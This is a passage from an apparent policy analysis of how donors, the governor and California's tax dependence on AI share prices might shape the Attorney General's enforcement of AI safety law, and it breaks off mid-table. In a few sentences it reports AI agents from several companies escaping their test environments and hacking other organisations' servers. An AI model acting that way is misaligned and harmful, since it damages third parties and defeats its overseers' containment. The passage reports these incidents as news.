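OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear among the larger donors to either candidate. Bonta would have raised far more than Gates even without the AI-linked gifts. Krieger's catering may matter more than its price suggests, because someone who caters a fundraiser has probably also helped to bring in guests, who donate and get to talk to the candidate. The filing does not show who came or what they gave.

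Bonta's campaign had some reason to need donors after paying $468,000 to Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a Silicon Valley law firm, according to Tampa Free Press' *California AG Burns Nearly $500K In Campaign Cash For Legal Defense*, which cited the television station KCRA. Federal investigators had questioned Bonta during a bribery inquiry that led to charges against two Oakland businessmen, David and Andy Duong. The indictment did not charge Bonta. His campaign adviser, Dan Newman, said the money covered legal help during the questioning, called the spending "absolutely proper", and said Bonta's involvement in the inquiry had ended.

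Replacing that money would take 24 donors giving the maximum. Bonta could afford the expense in a safe race, but an attorney general facing a close election might have become more anxious to please donors. California also sets no fixed limit on gifts to an official's legal defence fund, as long as the fund raises no more than the legal costs reasonably require. An AI company could therefore give much more to an attorney general's legal defence fund than to their campaign.

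The Oakland case also shows how donations can become a political liability. The two businessmen had given Bonta's re-election campaign $24,300, and the campaign said it returned their donations once the investigation began. If the engineer's allegation became public, donations from the accused executives would embarrass Bonta in the same way, and he might want to show that the money had not influenced him.

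### What companies gave DAGA and RAGA

Companies gave much more to the two national associations than to Bonta. Moore compiled their gifts from tax filings. The table covers January 2025 to June 2026.

| Company | To DAGA | To RAGA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Anthropic | None | $250,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | None |
| Google | $300,000 | At least $250,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
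| Amazon | $280,000 | At least $125,000 |

The timing of some gifts looks bad because Bonta was investigating the donors. OpenAI made its first gift to DAGA, $75,000, in April 2025, while two Democratic attorneys general, Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, were deciding whether to let the company restructure. Bonta's investigation of the plan ended in October 2025 after a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). xAI gave DAGA $25,000 in May 2026, when it was suing Bonta over a California transparency law and he was investigating its chatbot, Grok.

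The donations look like general lobbying by companies that expect trouble from many states. A month after first giving DAGA $75,000, OpenAI gave RAGA the same amount, although no Republican attorney general had a say in the restructuring. In the second quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon each gave the two associations equal amounts. Giving to DAGA would also be a clumsy way to influence one official, since DAGA can spend the money on any Democratic candidate in the country.

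The gifts are also small beside the associations' budgets. DAGA raised $28 million in 2025 and RAGA raised $29.3 million, both records, according to the Washington Examiner's *Donors turn their attention to top cop races in midterms*. That year OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon together gave DAGA $285,000, about 1% of its income. They gave more in the first half of 2026, but DAGA could still manage without any one of them.

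DAGA does not appear among Bonta's larger donors or the groups that spent independently for him. It also exists to elect attorneys general, so donating to it gives companies little direct influence over Bonta in his last term. Its support could matter much more to a first-term attorney general in a swing state or to candidates to succeed Bonta in 2030.

DAGA can still give donors access to attorneys general, whom they meet at its conferences. A company lawyer who has had dinner with Bonta can probably reach him more easily than an engineer who has access logs to show him.

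### Super PACs in California and Delaware

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, opposes most state regulation of AI. It has raised about $140 million, and its main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs, supports regulation and had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $40 million from Anthropic.

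In California, these groups and companies concentrated on lawmakers. Meta and Google set up a $10 million super PAC, California Leads, for legislative candidates. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated that technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on the state's legislative races and helped fund five of the ten biggest spenders.

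AI super PACs also spent about $2 million on California's US House races, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Groups that favour regulation spent about half of it opposing Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles and supporting his successful challenger, Angela Gonzales-Torres. Groups that favour lighter rules spent the rest supporting two winning candidates, one from each party. Public First Action separately gave $3.5 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

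They probably ignored Bonta because his race was safe. Companies may also care more about legislators because a bill affects the whole industry, while a lawsuit usually affects one company. Neither reason would apply if Bonta ran in a competitive race for governor or the Senate.

Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. That is more than twice what Bonta had raised for his re-election by October. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that such campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Bores lost narrowly, after three AI-focused groups had spent nearly $19 million supporting him. An attorney general who took on an AI company might therefore reasonably expect support from wealthy groups as well as opposition.

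Delaware's 2026 race for attorney general is the best example of AI money in a contest like Bonta's. OpenAI is legally based in Delaware, and Jennings, who had approved its restructuring alongside Bonta, faced two challengers in the Democratic primary. In August a new group called the Statehouse Fund began a $500,000 campaign to support her. It had just received $525,000 from Public First Action (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*). Jennings's own campaign had spent or saved only about $475,000 that year.

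The advertisements were about her lawsuits against the Trump administration and do not appear to have mentioned AI. Her main challenger, Dwayne Bensing, accused her of getting too close to companies she should be regulating. Her campaign manager replied that the Statehouse Fund supports regulation and probably liked her position on the need for "guardrails around AI". Anthropic said its gifts to Public First Action could not be used to influence an election. That may be true of the money it gave, but gifts for advocacy can free an organisation to spend its other funds on campaigns.

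Jennings also had the support of Michael Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer who had done limited legal work for OpenAI. He said his political committee was spending about $150,000 on her behalf and described her as a friend of more than 25 years. He also said that he had played no part in the restructuring talks and that OpenAI had given the committee nothing.

Jennings won the Democratic primary easily in September (Bouthier 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*), and her party kept every statewide office in November (Byrne 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). She was already the incumbent and the party's choice, so the $500,000 in AI-linked spending may not have changed the outcome. It does show that AI-linked groups will spend on an attorney general when the race is contested and campaigning in the state is cheap. Outside groups spent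 just over $3 million on all of Delaware's down-ballot races that year (Carlin 2026, *Delaware faces a future of outsized campaign spending*).

### Do gifts change what attorneys general do?

The most detailed evidence is more than a decade old. *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (Lipton, 2014), a New York Times investigation, drew on more than 6,000 emails from state offices. In one of its examples, 33 states began investigating the advertising of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, in January 2013.

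At a DAGA weekend at a beach hotel in Santa Monica, a lawyer for the drink's distributor told Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, that his office had joined the investigation. Koster said he had not known, phoned his office, and ordered his staff to withdraw by the end of the weekend. The lawyer's firm had given thousands of dollars to his campaigns. Koster denied that lobbying had influenced his office and blamed staff mistakes for decisions that had helped the firm's clients.

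The engineer should fear something close to what happened in Missouri. Deputies there had started work on a case when Attorney General Koster stopped it with a phone call, and the public found out only because a reporter obtained the emails. Other states could carry on without Koster, but only California's Attorney General can bring an SB 53 penalty case, so nobody else could pursue one if the office dropped it.

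The distributor of 5-Hour Energy gave more than $280,000 to attorneys general's political funds after the investigation began, and three states sued it anyway in July 2014. One was Washington, whose attorney general, Bob Ferguson, had personally asked the company for money while his staff were investigating it. The company compared such requests to demands for ransom. Some AI companies may also give because refusing an attorney general's fundraisers feels risky.

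Lipton's examples show that influence is possible, but he looked for suspicious cases, so he could not show how common they are. Wiedemann (2022), in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General*, tried to measure this with data on 230 elections between 1990 and 2018. Across the full sample, publicly traded companies that had donated to an attorney general were about as likely to be investigated as companies that had not.

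That comparison could hide a real effect, because companies that expect trouble may be most inclined to give. So Wiedemann also looked at very close elections, where chance largely decides the winner. Companies that had supported the narrow winner were about 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to be investigated over the next four years than companies that had supported the loser. The usual rate was 8 to 9%, so this would be a large reduction.

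The finding is fragile, however, because it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. In elections decided by less than five points, attorneys general had investigated only 53 of the 662 companies. When Wiedemann ran a different test that treated each election as a single unit, the effect on investigations disappeared. Connected companies also seemed to pay much smaller fines, but only 36 companies in those elections had paid any.

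Wiedemann excluded companies that gave to both candidates from the study, and speculated that attorneys general do not see such gifts as real commitment. If that is right, Google, Meta and Amazon may have bought little loyalty by giving equally to DAGA and RAGA. The study's data also include only cases that ended in a conviction, a settlement or a public announcement. No one outside the offices could count the investigations that attorneys general quietly dropped, and a donor's influence would be easiest to hide in those.

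Bonta's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against a simple exchange of money for leniency. OpenAI had given DAGA $200,000, yet he served it with an investigative subpoena in September 2026, five weeks before the election (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on November 15 (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). By then he had won his last election as Attorney General and had less need of DAGA's help, but he had announced the investigation in August, before the election. Meta's gifts did not spare it either, and KQED's *AG Rob Bonta Breaks Down California's Legal Fights with Trump* lists a settlement with the company among the subjects of a 2026 interview.

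These cases are weaker evidence of how the office would treat a private warning. OpenAI's security incidents were already public when Bonta opened his investigation, so ignoring them would have hurt him far more than losing a donor, but he could ignore the engineer without anyone noticing. A gift, or the hope of one, is most likely to matter in a case like the engineer's, where the evidence is uncertain and a deputy could defend either decision.

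On the available evidence, donations probably have a small effect on most decisions in Bonta's office, and access probably matters more. Bonta's safe seat and reliance on unions both reduce the effect of donations, but a run for higher office could quickly increase it.

### Gifts from a rival's staff

AI money could also make the Attorney General too eager to pursue one company. Leike had worked at Anthropic and had publicly criticised OpenAI, and Krieger was a senior Anthropic executive when he catered the fundraiser. Encode had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Bonta sued OpenAI a year after the fundraiser and had brought no case against Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers could easily present that sequence as evidence of improper influence.

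There are good innocent explanations. OpenAI had a serious public incident, and Bonta's office already knew the company well from the restructuring. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so people worried about OpenAI may have given to Bonta because he was willing to confront it. The known gifts from Leike and Krieger came to about $20,400, or 0.7% of his total by late July. Anthropic told Transformer that its employees make political donations as private citizens.

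In September 2026, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He had reason to, since Mission Local reported that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' servers. If his office thoroughly investigates the incidents at OpenAI but never seriously examines comparable ones at Anthropic, the innocent explanations for the difference will become less convincing.

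A future campaign would make this problem bigger. Anthropic employees had made more than $880,000 in federal political donations by the end of March 2026, compared with a little over $300,000 from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees and Wiener more than $110,000. If Bonta ran for the Senate with a reputation for enforcing AI safety law, he could hope for similar support. This gives him a financial reason to be tough on AI companies, which partly offsets the threat from Leading the Future, but less reason to be tough on Anthropic.

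So it might matter where the engineer works. Many of the donors who care most about AI safety would welcome a case against OpenAI's executives. If the executives worked at Anthropic, some of the same donors might know them personally, trust their intentions and doubt the engineer's account. Their doubts could affect the case if Bonta asked a few well-informed acquaintances whether the allegation sounded plausible, even if he did no one a favour.

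## Can a governor who favours the industry hold the Attorney General back?

A governor has easier access to the Attorney General than any donor does. Gavin Newsom, governor since 2019, has also vetoed two AI bills that would have given the Attorney General strong new powers. But a governor cannot dismiss an Attorney General, and Newsom's term ends on January 4, 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, is a former Attorney General who has raised far more money from people who work in AI than Bonta, the current Attorney General, has.

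### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have made the Attorney General the main enforcer of AI safety two years before the office sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The office could therefore have sued over an imminent threat before a model hurt anyone. But the bill was about catastrophes and might not have applied to the executives in the engineer's case.

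Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it lacked an empirical basis. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

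Newsom's objection about size looks weak in hindsight, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to developers of very large models. The industry's importance to California probably mattered at least as much. Newsom noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have threatened California's place as a global hub of innovation. Opposition within his own party also made the veto easier to defend. According to Mission Local, eight Democratic members of Congress from California had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical".

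Newsom (2025), in *SB 53 Signing Message*, welcomed SB 53, the later law, as a way for the state to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. The law gave the Attorney General penalties to enforce but left out the liability in SB 1047. *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* (San Francisco Public Press) reported that lawmakers had weakened key provisions amid intense lobbying by AI companies. The Governor of California's announcement (2025) said that the Department of Technology, which answers to the governor, would recommend updates to the law every year.

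Bonta does not appear to have taken a public side on either bill, so Newsom didn't overrule him on frontier AI safety. But Newsom did decide which law Bonta would have to work with.

### Children's chatbots

Bonta supported AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsday reported that the Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, ten times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

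Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. He supported the bill's aim but thought its restrictions too broad, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*. In a passage PYMNTS quoted, he argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. That is a reasonable worry about a badly drafted ban, but the Senate had already narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and the worst kinds of behaviour, and removed several provisions that opponents disliked, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto, AB 1064*.

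In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed its failure on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. The companies did lobby, but the governor already worried about driving them away and may not have needed much persuading.

Newsom also signed several child safety bills that day, covering age verification, suicide and self-harm protocols for chatbots and social media platforms, and social media warnings (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership*, 2025). Bonta had sponsored the bill on social media warnings, AB 56. The chatbot law, SB 243, lets injured users sue but creates no new penalty for the Attorney General to seek.

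### Newsom's change of course in 2026

Newsom became much tougher on AI companies in his last year. In March 2026 he ordered his administration to explore stricter standards for AI companies that sell to the state. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) presented the order as a response to weaker federal rules. In *California’s AI contradiction*, the free-market R Street Institute complained that the order lacked the evidence he had demanded when he vetoed SB 1047.

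The larger change came after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

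On September 30 the governor signed a group of bills that unions wanted, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). One stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. He had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, the year before. He also signed a biosecurity law the same day that requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out.

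In November his administration proposed much more. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wolffe's *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Newsom said on December 1 he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for such laws before they passed.

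Bonta was moving in the same direction. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry was obeying California law. He sued OpenAI three days before Newsom published his recommendations. Nothing suggests that the governor tried to hold him back.

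"Industry-friendly" therefore describes Newsom fairly well up to 2025 but poorly since September 2026. Even in the earlier period he signed many AI laws, though he tended to choose versions that companies could accept. He changed his mind after the dangers became public and voters became alarmed. The engineer's allegation is still private, so Newsom's behaviour in 2024 is probably the better guide to how a governor would react to it.

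### Who is in charge of whom?

Article V, Section 13 of the California Constitution gives the Attorney General direct supervision over every district attorney and sheriff, but its phrase "subject to the powers and duties of the Governor" seems to place the Attorney General under the governor's command. The California Supreme Court has interpreted the phrase in one important case, where the Attorney General had tried to sue the governor.

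In 1977 Governor Jerry Brown signed a law giving state employees the right to bargain collectively, and a conservative legal group challenged it in court. Attorney General George Deukmejian's office first advised the state officials who had to defend the law. Deukmejian then withdrew as their lawyer and filed his own case against Brown, asking the courts to strike the law down.

The California Supreme Court threw out Deukmejian's case in *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown* (1981). Justice Stanley Mosk, a former attorney general, wrote the opinion, three colleagues joined it, and Justice Frank Richardson dissented. The court gave two main reasons. First, the Attorney General owes clients the same loyalty as any other lawyer, so he could stop representing state officials who he thought were breaking the law, but could not then oppose them in court. Second, if a governor and an Attorney General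 disagree about how to carry out the state's laws, the constitution leaves it to the governor to decide what the public interest requires.

That second reason could matter a great deal in an AI case. Suppose Bonta wanted to sue the engineer's company and the governor told him the suit was against the public interest. SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop* argues that a governor can direct the Attorney General to stop defending death sentences on appeal, based on the governor's "supreme executive power" and a statute that lets the governor supervise the conduct of all executive officers. The same reasoning could apply to a case against a company.

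There are also good arguments that a governor could not block a case against an AI company. Deukmejian had sued his own clients, but an AI company is not the Attorney General's client. Micheli (2021), in *What is the Role of the California Attorney General?*, notes that state courts have recognised the Attorney General's power to file any civil action unless the Legislature restricts it. SB 53 makes the Attorney General the only official who can seek its penalties, and the Legislature's choice of enforcer would mean little if a governor could forbid such a case.

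Lawyers don't agree on how far the 1981 decision goes. The H2O online legal casebook entry *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown* reads it as making the Attorney General subject to the governor on litigation decisions and denying the office any common law authority, but says that actual practice in California "remains murky". Micheli describes broad powers that come from the common law. A governor has no settled power to order a case like the engineer's dropped, but a court might uphold such an order.

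Newsom's conduct suggests that governors avoid testing whether they can direct the Attorney General. He suspended executions in March 2019, but the Attorney General's office under Becerra kept defending death sentences in court. In 2020 Newsom filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting an argument made by Donte McDaniel, a death row prisoner, and opposed by Becerra's office. Ordering Becerra to change sides would have been simpler, so Newsom either doubted that he could or did not want the fight.

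The governor cannot dismiss California's elected Attorney General, who can be removed early only through impeachment by the Legislature or a recall by the voters. According to H2O's *The Structure of the Office of the Attorney General*, attorneys general in 48 states do not serve at the governor's will.

A formal order to Bonta would be a foolish way to protect an AI company. If he refused, the dispute would go to court, and the governor would have to explain in public why the executives deserved protection. The order would also reveal an investigation that might otherwise have stayed secret. A private request would avoid these risks, and Bonta could drop the case without telling anyone that the governor had asked.

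### What happened at Activision Blizzard

State lawyers who work under the governor have less protection. In July 2021 the Department of Fair Employment and Housing, a civil rights agency whose director the governor appoints, sued the video game company Activision Blizzard. The department alleged that the company paid women less than men and tolerated sexual harassment.

In April 2022 Bloomberg reported that the agency's chief counsel, Janette Wipper, had lost her job and that her assistant chief counsel, Melanie Proctor, was resigning in protest. Proctor told colleagues in an email that Newsom's office had repeatedly demanded advance notice of the agency's legal strategy. She wrote that the interference increased as the agency kept winning in state court, and that Wipper lost her job for trying to protect the agency's independence. Newsom's office called the allegation of interference categorically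 false.

Nobody has proved Proctor's account, and a governor's office might have ordinary reasons to ask about a major lawsuit by one of its own agencies. In December 2023 Activision agreed to pay about $54 million, three times what it had paid to settle a federal case over similar complaints, but the agency withdrew its allegations of widespread sexual harassment. If Newsom's staff wanted to end the case, they failed, but it is impossible to tell from the settlement whether they weakened it.

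Bonta is elected separately from the governor, which protects him from what Proctor said happened to Wipper. Newsom could not have dismissed him for pressing a case too hard, and Bonta does not have to share his strategy with the governor's staff. This protection probably matters most in a long investigation, when a company has months to complain to people in Sacramento.

The Attorney General's independence from the governor does much less to protect his deputies. Civil service rules make most of them hard to dismiss, but Bonta can still move them to other work or refuse to approve their case. If executives at the engineer's company had a friend in the governor's office, that friend would have to persuade Bonta. If he agreed, he could stop the investigation himself, leaving the deputies in much the same position as Wipper and Proctor.

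### Money

The governor has more direct control over the office's budget. He proposes a state budget each January, the Legislature passes its own version, and he can then reduce or strike out individual items. Restoring an item takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

In 1987 Deukmejian, by then governor, used this power to remove the money for enforcing workplace safety rules in private companies, and the department in charge stopped enforcing them for lack of funds. Six workers sued, and the court concluded that their case had merit (opinion reproduced on FindLaw). Voters restored the programme in 1988. Deukmejian had by then shut down a whole area of enforcement for more than a year without ordering anyone to drop a case.

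A governor would find it hard to do the same to an AI investigation. A team the size of the one suing OpenAI is a tiny part of a department that spends more than a billion dollars a year, and it has no budget item of its own, so a governor would have to cut consumer protection generally to reduce its funding. Penalties also fund some of that work, because state law reserves those collected under the Unfair Competition Law for consumer protection enforcement, although the Legislature still has to approve the spending.

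A governor can more easily influence the office's future work. SB 53 provided no money for enforcement, so the office would need new funding to hire its own specialists in frontier models, who could read an engineer's access logs and judge whether an account of events made sense. The governor could leave that funding out of the January budget proposal, and few people would notice because no existing team would be cut.

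A governor can also encourage the Attorney General, as Newsom did with the lawsuits against the Trump administration. He called a special session of the Legislature two days after the 2024 presidential election to fund them, and signed the $25 million for Bonta's department the following February. Both men wanted the lawsuits, and the money gave Bonta another reason to continue them.

Governors can also take money that the Attorney General has won. In 2012 Attorney General Kamala Harris secured about $410 million for the state in a national settlement with five banks over mortgage abuses. Brown, governor again by then, used much of it to cover a budget shortfall, although Harris argued that it should help people keep their homes. A state appeals court ruled in 2018 that the state had unlawfully diverted $331 million. If governors treat large settlements as income, they have some reason to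 favour cases against rich AI companies, though not the engineer's case, which would bring in little money.

### Vetoes, jobs and endorsements

A veto has little downside for a governor and can shape the Attorney General's work for years. Bonta cannot use a penalty that Newsom vetoed. The effect is also indirect, and no one would call it interference because vetoing bills is an ordinary part of a governor's job. Bonta might also hold back on a case the governor disliked while a bill Bonta had sponsored was waiting for the governor's signature.

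Newsom appointed Bonta in 2021, but Bonta has since won two elections, so he owes Newsom less than he did then. When the office falls vacant, the governor nominates a replacement and both houses of the Legislature must confirm the choice, according to Ballotpedia's *Attorney General of California*. The former officeholder's chief deputy runs the office in the meantime. If Bonta left before 2031, perhaps for the US Senate or a federal post, Becerra would nominate the person who took over his cases. A new Attorney General who wanted to drop a difficult AI case could do so in the first few weeks and blame the predecessor's judgement.

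The governor also fills vacancies in California's US Senate seats and on the state Supreme Court. Such an appointment may matter more than any campaign contribution to a politician in his last term with no obvious next job. In 2021, Newsom appointed another statewide officeholder, then secretary of state Alex Padilla, to replace Harris in the Senate. An ambitious Attorney General therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the governor, even if the governor never mentions an appointment.

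A governor's endorsement would help in a crowded Democratic primary, but Bonta currently faces no primary. If he ran for governor in 2030, he might face Becerra, and a well-known case against an AI company that Becerra had treated gently would then give Bonta an advantage.

### Cal OES and its reports

The governor's control of information could matter more than any of these favours. Under SB 53, Cal OES receives both the incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal use. Cal OES is part of the governor's office, and the governor appoints its director.

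Cal OES has already interpreted SB 53 narrowly in one important case. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told lawmakers in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow may well have been right about the law. Mission Local noted that SB 53 covers only a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and these agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

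Bonta opened an investigation anyway. He didn't need a report to Cal OES, because OpenAI had published the incident and he could use other laws. If no company had published an incident and Cal OES didn't consider it reportable, his office might never hear of it.

SB 53 depends on government bodies checking what companies say about their own risks. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to settle basic questions, including how much detail companies' safety frameworks need and how officials should sort incident information. A governor who favoured the industry could settle many of these through appointments and staffing. For example, Cal OES might set a high threshold for passing reports on, or have too few staff to read the summaries carefully.

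The 1981 decision makes this harder for Bonta to challenge. His office normally represents state agencies, and if his deputies had advised Cal OES on whether to share a report, he probably could not then sue the agency for withholding it. He could still subpoena the company, using the engineer's warning to decide what to ask for.

Newsom's November proposals could increase the governor's control. If the Legislature gives an agency under the governor the power to shut down a dangerous model, an official whom the governor can replace would control the fastest remedy for the engineer's problem. The Attorney General could still sue if the governor did not act, but a lawsuit would be slower.

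### Becerra's promises and donors

Becerra said little about AI until he won. In August 2026, *Xavier Becerra gets to play it safe in the race for governor* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he was still not saying what he would do in office. A month later, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

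Two weeks after the election, Becerra was much more definite. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust had to come from "verification, not pinky promises". Wolffe also quoted his promise to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

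Becerra made these promises when he no longer needed votes or campaign money, which is some reason to believe them. But they were also easy to make in the same week that Newsom published a popular plan. A better test will be whether Becerra's first budget proposal, due by January 10, six days after he takes office, includes money for enforcement. Another test will be whether he calls a special session, which would let new AI laws take effect sooner.

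Becerra had already raised plenty of money from his donors. The first figure below comes from Paviour's *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks*, and most of the others come from Mission Local and the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026).

| Donor | Amount | Given to | When in 2026 |
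|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen Anthropic employees | About $470,000 | Becerra | Last weeks before the June primary |
| Anthropic employees | At least $255,000 | Becerra | After the primary |
| Meta | $245,000 | A committee supporting him | May 29 |
| Uber | $1 million | The same committee | May 22 |
| Ron Conway and family | More than $235,000 | Becerra | After the primary |
| Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator | $39,200 | Becerra | June 26 |
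| Evan Spiegel, co-founder of Snap | $39,200 | Becerra | June 26 |

The dozen employees in the first row gave an average of almost exactly $39,200 each, the legal maximum. So many maximum gifts in a few weeks suggest that the donors, or someone raising money for Becerra, organised them. Anthropic's employees gave him at least $725,000 in total, about 12 times the sum of all clearly AI-linked gifts to Bonta by late July. Candidates for governor can accept four times as much from each donor, but that explains only part of the difference.

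Many of the technology investors first supported Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, who came sixth in the primary despite about $15 million in backing. They switched to Becerra once he was likely to win. Rich Robinson, a Democratic strategist, told Mission Local that the investors did not want to be "shut out of the Becerra administration". Donors like these are paying for access, and some of them will want light regulation.

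The Anthropic employees gave early, when Becerra could still have lost, and many people at the company favour stricter AI laws. Their donations may make him more willing to regulate the industry, but could also make him more willing to believe Anthropic's executives if an engineer accused them of wrongdoing. Meta gave to an outside committee. It was facing state regulation on several fronts, so it had obvious reasons to want a friendly governor, whatever he thought about frontier AI.

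None of these donors has a direct claim on Bonta. But a donor who cannot persuade the Attorney General can ask the governor to try, and that request would not appear in the Attorney General's campaign records. Someone checking whether AI money had influenced a dropped case would have to look at Becerra's donors as well as Bonta's.

### A former Attorney General as governor

When Becerra was Attorney General, Governor Newsom let him keep defending death sentences even though Newsom was trying to end executions. Becerra may feel that he owes his successor, Bonta, the same freedom. Because he has run the office, he would also understand better than most governors if Bonta's deputies needed incident reports from Cal OES or money for technical experts.

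A governor's past service as Attorney General is not much reassurance, though. Deukmejian had held the office before he cut off workplace safety enforcement, and so had Brown before he took the mortgage money. As governors, both had a budget to balance. Deukmejian had even gone to the Supreme Court to defend the Attorney General's independence, and lost less than two years before he became governor.

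Becerra's legal experience could also make his opinion harder to ignore. If a governor without that experience told Bonta to leave an AI company alone, Bonta might easily recognise the request as a favour to donors. Becerra could instead say that the engineer had seen too little of what the model produced, that a judge would probably throw the case out, and that he would not have brought it himself. This advice might be honest and even right, but Bonta would have little way of knowing whether the executives had spoken to Becerra first.

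## Does California's income from AI make the Attorney General less willing to act?

Becerra's first budget will depend heavily on the share prices of technology companies, including some that Bonta might have to investigate. The Attorney General does not write the budget or collect taxes, but the governor and legislators have good reason to want the AI boom to last, and they might see a lawsuit against a leading AI company as a threat to it.

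### Why the budget follows technology shares

California's main account, the General Fund, pays for schools, health care, prisons and most other state services. The personal income tax supplies more than two thirds of it, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2017), the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. Rates rise from 1% on the lowest incomes to 13.3% on income above $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025) reported that the richest 1% of Californians pay nearly half of the tax. Their incomes depend much more on the stock market than a teacher's or nurse's does.

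Some of California's income from AI comes from capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares for more than they paid. The federal government taxes long-held gains at lower rates than wages, but California taxes both at the same rates. People who keep their shares owe no tax on the rise in value, so a founder can become very rich without paying much income tax.

Employees' stock pay is a steadier source of tax revenue. Many technology companies promise their staff restricted stock units, which turn into ordinary shares in instalments, often every month or quarter. The Legislative Analyst's Office explains that each instalment counts as ordinary income, valued at that day's share price. The employer usually sells some of the shares immediately and sends the proceeds to the state and federal governments as tax.

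Suppose an employee is due 100 shares this quarter. At $200 a share, they add $20,000 to the employee's taxable income. If the price doubles, they add $40,000, and the state collects at least twice as much tax on them even though the employee has had no pay rise. If the price halves, they add only $10,000, and the tax on them falls by at least half.

The pandemic showed how little the state's income depends on most workers. Nearly 3 million Californians lost their jobs within weeks in 2020, and the state planned for a $54 billion shortfall. By November, its three largest taxes were bringing in 22% more than budgeted. As the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026) explains, most of the lost jobs had paid less than $20 an hour, while high earners kept theirs and share prices rose.

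### How much of it comes from AI?

The Legislative Analyst's Office has published several estimates. They overlap and measure different things, so they cannot be added together.

| What it measures | Estimate | Published |
|---|---|---|
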